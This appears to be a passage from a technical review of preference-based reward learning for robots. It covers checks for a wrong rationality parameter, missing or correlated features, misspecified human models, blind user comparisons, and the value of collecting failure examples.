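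### Recovering a reward that the researchers know

When researchers simulate the user or assign a goal to participants, they can compare the learned reward with the true one. Many papers report the alignment between the two sets of weights, but high alignment doesn't guarantee the right behaviour. In the earlier example, the balanced user has weights of (0.6, 0.8), and the robot chooses between fast, balanced and careful behaviours. Learned weights of (0.39, 0.92) have an alignment of 0.97 but make the robot choose the careful behaviour, which gives this user a true reward of 2.40 instead of 2.84. Weights of (0.84, 0.54) have a lower alignment, 0.94, but lead to the right choice. A paper should therefore also report how much true reward the robot loses by using the learned weights.

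The result also depends on the situations used to compare the rewards. Tien and colleagues measured the distance between learned and true rewards with EPIC, which ignores differences that can't change the best policy. In their feeding task, the reward learned from noisy answers was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect answers on the training data (0.136 against 0.165). In the situations that the robots encountered after training on the rewards, the one learned from noisy answers was farther away (0.164 against 0.130).

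If simulated users follow the same model as the learner, such as the Bradley-Terry model with the same features and the same β, the test can reveal programming errors, poor approximations and badly chosen questions. It can't show what happens when a person cares about something the features leave out or makes mistakes the model doesn't assume, because the simulated users do neither.

Recent papers still rely on this kind of test. In Merker and colleagues' simulations, a user who hears an explanation considers only the features the robot names, exactly as the program assumes, so the explanation always works perfectly. Zhou and Biyik also used simulated answers for their main results, and their method's accuracy fell sharply with crowd-sourced answers.

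A stricter simulation gives the user and the learner different models. For example, Tien and colleagues simulated users who gave too little weight to the early part of a trajectory, skipped comparisons between two bad trajectories, or gave the wrong answer 10% of the time.

### Letting people judge the behaviour

The most direct check is to let people choose between the old and new behaviour without knowing which is which. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a version of this in RoboArena, a benchmark that several laboratories use to test robot policies. An evaluator picks a task, and the benchmark runs several randomly selected policies from similar starting positions without identifying them. The evaluator scores each run from 0 to 100, says which of two runs they prefer and explains why.

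A designer could do the same at home with two policies, shuffling their order and using scenes that didn't appear in training. A user with no preference has a 5.5% chance of choosing the new behaviour in at least eight of ten trials, and a 1.1% chance of choosing it in at least nine. Nine choices out of ten are therefore fairly strong evidence that this one user prefers the new behaviour.

Ten trials can miss a rare failure. If the new policy spills the coffee once in 50 runs on average, the user has only an 18% chance of seeing a spill in ten trials. The designer should also record whether the robot completes the task, since retraining can overwrite the original task's reward. Beating random settings, as learning did in several of the earlier studies, doesn't show that it beats an engineer's standard settings.

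Researchers ask people how tiring the process was and whether they were satisfied. These ratings can show that a method is too demanding for its users, but they don't measure the learned behaviour. People preferred CMA-ES-IG, for example, although information gain was slightly more accurate in simulations with few features. A rating at the end of a session also can't show whether the user will still like the behaviour after a month.

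### When β is wrong

Suppose a user cares only about speed, with weights of (1, 0), but mistakenly answers B when the feature difference is (2, −2). The program repeats the question, and the user answers A every time. The table shows the probabilities of the speed-only and balanced candidates, starting from equal priors for all three candidates.

| Answers so far | Speed only, β = 1 | Balanced, β = 1 | Speed only, β = 5 | Balanced, β = 5 |
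|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7.5% | 37.4% | 0.002% | 46.8% |
| B, then one A | 23.3% | 53.4% | 0.04% | 99.9% |
| B, then two A | 45.9% | 47.9% | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| B, then three A | 67.0% | 31.8% | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| B, then four A | 82.0% | 17.8% | 20.3% | 79.7% |
| B, then five A | 91.0% | 9.0% | 68.2% | 31.8% |

The true user moves back ahead after three correct answers with β = 1 and after five with β = 5. The gap is only two answers because a higher β also gives each correct answer more weight. The larger danger is that the program stops asking questions before it can recover. With β = 5, it assigns 99.9% probability to the wrong user after one mistake and one correct answer, so a program that stops at high confidence would stop there.

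If β is too low, the program treats reliable answers as noise, asks more questions than it needs to, and stays too close to its prior. A designer can recognise a β that is too high or too low by checking calibration. Predictions come true less often than stated when β is too high and more often when it is too low.

Repeating a few questions gives a more direct test. If the question above were asked twice, a speed-only user with a β of 1 would give two different answers 21% of the time, and one with a β of 5 about once in 11,000 attempts. The repeats should come much later, with the two trajectories in swapped positions, so the user is less likely to remember their first answer.

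The program can also learn both β and the weights. Suppose β is equally likely to be 1 or 5 at first. After the user answers B once and A three times, the probability that β is 1 rises to 98.8%, because a user with a β of 5 would be very unlikely to contradict themselves on this question. This works only if all the candidate weight vectors have the same length.

A single β may still be too simple, because someone can be reliable about the laptop but inattentive to the person nearby. Merker and colleagues therefore give each feature its own β. However, their program sets these values from its diagnosis of the demonstrations instead of learning them from the answers, so a misdiagnosed feature also gets the wrong β.

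### When a feature is missing

Suppose a user cares only about motor noise, which isn't among the features. The program asks ten questions with the usual difference of (2, −2), and the faster route happens to be quieter in five of them. The user therefore chooses the faster route five times and the slower one five times.

With β fixed at 1, the program assigns 97% probability to the balanced user. That user is nearly indifferent between the two routes, so random-looking answers fit this candidate better than the others. Bayes' rule only compares the candidates on the list, so one of them can get a high probability even if none explains the answers well.

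Suppose the program also allows β = 0, which means that none of its rewards explains the answers, and gives β = 0 and β = 1 equal prior probabilities. The ten answers then raise the probability of β = 0 to 78%. The probability of the balanced user falls from 97% to 47%, because answers that the rewards can't explain shouldn't change the belief about the weights.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues use this idea to detect missing features in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), which extends work they first presented in 2018. Their program keeps a joint belief over the weights and β. If the most probable β is below a threshold for every possible list of weights, the program treats the person's input as something its features can't explain. The robot can then ask for clarification or ignore the input.

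In one example, a robot arm moves a cup to a table using three features: efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. A perfect demonstration of staying near the table leads to a high probability on the right weights and a high β. A real person's slightly clumsy demonstration leads to the right weights with a lower β. When a simulated demonstrator instead keeps the cup away from a person, which isn't one of the features, the probability spreads almost evenly over the weights and concentrates on the lowest values of β.

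Physical corrections need a faster calculation, because the robot has to respond while it is moving. Bobu and colleagues therefore compare the person's push with the gentlest push that would have changed the features by the same amount:

estimated β = k / (2λ × (effort of the push − effort of the gentlest push))

Here k is the number of joints the push can affect, effort is the sum of the squared joint torques, and λ sets how much people dislike effort. With k = 7 and λ = 1, a push that wastes 0.5 units of effort gives an estimate of 7, while one that wastes 7 units gives 0.5. A push that wastes a lot of effort suggests that the person was trying to change something the features don't capture. The program learns from earlier examples how likely each estimate is when the features explain a push, and makes smaller updates for less likely estimates.

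In another example, the robot's only feature was distance to the table, and a person pushed the arm to keep a mug upright. A program with a fixed β wrongly changed the weight on table distance, which made the arm oscillate. A version that estimated β avoided this error by mostly ignoring the pushes, but the robot still couldn't learn to keep the mug upright unless someone added the missing feature.

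The detector can miss an error when the comparisons don't vary enough. If the slower route had been quieter in all ten questions, the user would have chosen it every time. The program would have assigned a 98% probability to their caring about clearance, and its estimate of β would have been high. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that known features can sometimes explain such input well, especially in more flexible models, and that only varied input can then expose the error. They tested the method only on demonstrations and corrections, with a few features, so it still needs to be tested on comparisons.

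Tien and colleagues show that a policy can fail when the reward network lacks a relevant feature. In their simulated task, a robot brought food to a person's mouth. When the reward network received all the relevant features, the resulting policy succeeded 97% of the time. When it received no information about the food, success fell to 4%, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the missing information was needed only to learn the right reward.

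### When features vary together

Even a complete list of features can mislead the program if two of them always change together. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives an example from CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. A program can learn to run to the right rather than to get the coin. This is called causal confusion because the program relies on something that accompanies the real cause of a reward.

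In three simulated tasks, Tien and colleagues used each task's true reward to answer 52,326 comparisons, trained a neural network on the answers, and then trained a policy on the network's reward.

| Task | Test answers predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
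| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin because fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high rewards in the training data. The feeding robot usually approached from the front, so a smaller signed distance to the mouth usually meant better feeding. The learned reward kept rising as the distance became negative, so the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the person's head.

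In all three tasks, the learned reward gave these failing policies a higher score than it gave the policies trained on the true reward, so poor policy training can't explain the failures. More comparisons helped with feeding, where success rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 60% with 52,326, but barely helped with scratching. Causal confusion is not inevitable, since the larger datasets produced roughly the right reward for a simulated running robot whose true reward depended mainly on forward speed.

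In one test, the simulated user followed the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, and about 3% of the labels were wrong. These errors made the resulting behaviour much worse, even though accuracy on test comparisons stayed high.

These networks gave single best estimates, and a Bayesian program could avoid some of the errors. Suppose every faster route in the data also tilts the mug more, so each comparison has a difference of (1, 1) in speed and tilt. A user who dislikes tilt and one who dislikes speed would then give the same answers. A posterior gives probability to both explanations, so the program can look for a fast route that keeps the mug level and ask the user about it. The designer can spot the problem from a posterior that stays wide in one direction, or from sampled reward functions that rank the training comparisons the same way but score the new policy differently.

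But this helps only if the model includes the right reward. A linear reward on signed distance can't represent "close to the mouth from either side", so its posterior could narrow around the same mistake the feeding network made. The program also can't include a fast, level route in its questions if its collection contains none.

Removing irrelevant features is another repair. It greatly improved results on the reaching task, and they got steadily better as Tien and colleagues removed more features. It didn't help with feeding, where the misleading feature was also relevant. For scratching, adding a feature that directly recorded a successful scratch greatly improved the results, although this could already be computed from the network's inputs. Penalising the policy for leaving the training data made the results worse, because the robot learned to exploit the penalty too.

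Engineers can also inspect the learned reward before training a policy on it. Bewley and colleagues represent the reward as a decision tree with about 20 outcomes, each reached through tests such as whether a distance is above a threshold. Their trees performed about as well as neural networks in simulated aircraft tasks. In a tree for the feeding robot, an engineer could notice a rule that rewards a spoon behind the head. Someone still has to recognise that the rule is wrong, which gets harder as the tree grows.

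### When the model of the person is wrong

People can also differ from the model in ways that no value of β describes. They may look only a few steps ahead, misjudge how the robot moves, or judge short clips by regret when the program assumes they judge by total reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how far such errors carry over into the learned reward. It studies demonstrations and single best estimates, so its results apply only indirectly to a posterior from comparisons.

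In the worst case, the learned reward can be very far from the true one even when the model predicts behaviour almost perfectly. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, one can prove that a person could exist who fits this description. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data, so this case is unlikely in practice.

Under a further assumption, they prove a more reassuring limit:

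average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence

The KL divergence compares the person's actual behaviour with the behaviour the model predicts, averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant c is the minimum curvature of an action's log probability as the reward parameters change. With c = 1 and a divergence of 0.02, the squared error is at most 0.04, so the typical error is at most 0.2. Halving that limit would require a divergence one quarter as large.

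A single comparison doesn't satisfy the assumption when the reward has several weights. If two routes differ only in speed, the clearance weight doesn't affect the probability of either answer, so the curve is flat in that direction and c is zero. Any similar guarantee for comparisons would need questions that together test every weight.

Hong and colleagues then tested simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over chance events. Small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The program's estimate of the landing site steadily improved as the researchers made its model match the players' behaviour more closely. This is encouraging, but the reward in that test had only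 one unknown number.

*Human irrationality* (2021) found that using the wrong model of a person did much more harm than the person's irrationality itself. In one of its examples, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a better one farther away. A program that models the person's choices as noisy but far-sighted infers that the nearby reward is almost as good, an error it would avoid by modelling the short-sightedness.

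For comparisons, the practical check is to fit two or three models of the answers and see which best predicts new answers. If the models disagree about how the robot should behave, the designer should ask more questions before changing the policy. More answers of the same kind won't necessarily help, since they may only make the program more confident in the wrong model.

### The case for collecting bad behaviour

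General reward models score a robot's result using a video of the robot and the instruction it was given. Tian and colleagues argue that these models need many more examples of failed, clumsy and dangerous behaviour. Developers train them mostly on successful recordings, because robots usually learn by copying good demonstrations and researchers tend to filter out the rest.

Researchers tested three models that score robot runs by checking how often each model ranked two runs from RoboArena's recordings in the same order as the human evaluator. Guessing would agree 50% of the time. The models agreed 72% to 77% of the time on picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% on using tools. In a separate test, the researchers' own robot was told to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave the run high scores.

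The researchers then gave one of the models examples of failure in its prompt. Written descriptions barely helped. Adding videos of real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding moment-by-moment scores for the failures raised it by about 10% even on the hardest ones. These examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gains could be smaller on a new task.

Training a model on examples of failure may not be enough to make it recognise failure. *Physical AI* describes RoboReward, a family of models whose training data includes failures and partial progress, and reports that they beat larger models on short tasks. But *TrustRoboReward* (2026) describes a case where a robot had to put an onion in a pot and instead put an egg on it. Two RoboReward models scored this 4 and 5 out of 5, when the right score was 1. This is one hand-picked case from a paper that proposes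 a competing model, so it shows only that such errors still occur.

Tian and colleagues argue for collecting failures, even if measuring uncertainty would take fewer resources, because a program that has seen only good behaviour can't learn how often it wrongly approves of bad behaviour. This is a fair reply to claims of calibration, but uncertainty is still useful because a Bayesian program with a broad belief about collisions can act cautiously and ask about them before it has seen one. The two approaches may work best together, since a single recording of a bad policy was enough to correct the Bayesian bound in the Seaquest experiment.

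The argument conflicts with the advice to show users only safe behaviour, and following that advice is essential when every trial happens on someone's body. But showing only safe examples can mislead the program. Suppose a user wants the mug kept at least 20 cm from a laptop and sees only routes that pass 30 to 50 cm away. All of these distances are acceptable to the user, who therefore always chooses the faster route. The program learns that clearance hardly matters, and the robot then takes an even faster route 5 cm from the laptop.

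For a robot arm, the user can judge bad behaviour in a simulation or on video without any risk. Tian and colleagues also recommend keeping the failures that already happen during testing and normal use, and using them to improve simulators that can generate more failures. An exoskeleton wearer can't tell from a video how a bad setting feels, so the designer has to rely on engineering limits. Those limits must also apply when the robot acts on what it has learned, because answers about safe settings provide little information about unsafe ones.

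### Judging a published claim

A reader can use these questions to judge a claim that a method learns what people want:

- Did real people answer the comparisons, or did a program answer them with the same model that the learner assumes?
- If people took part, did they express their own preferences or follow a goal from the researchers?
- Did the researchers run the resulting policy, or only measure how well the reward predicted answers?
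- Did the tests include behaviour unlike the training data, including failures?
- Did people compare the old and new behaviour without knowing which was which?
- Was the alternative a sensible one, such as an engineer's settings, and did it receive the same number of answers?
- Did any test deliberately use a wrong β, leave out a feature or change how the user answers?
- How many people took part, and did the method work for most of them or only on average?
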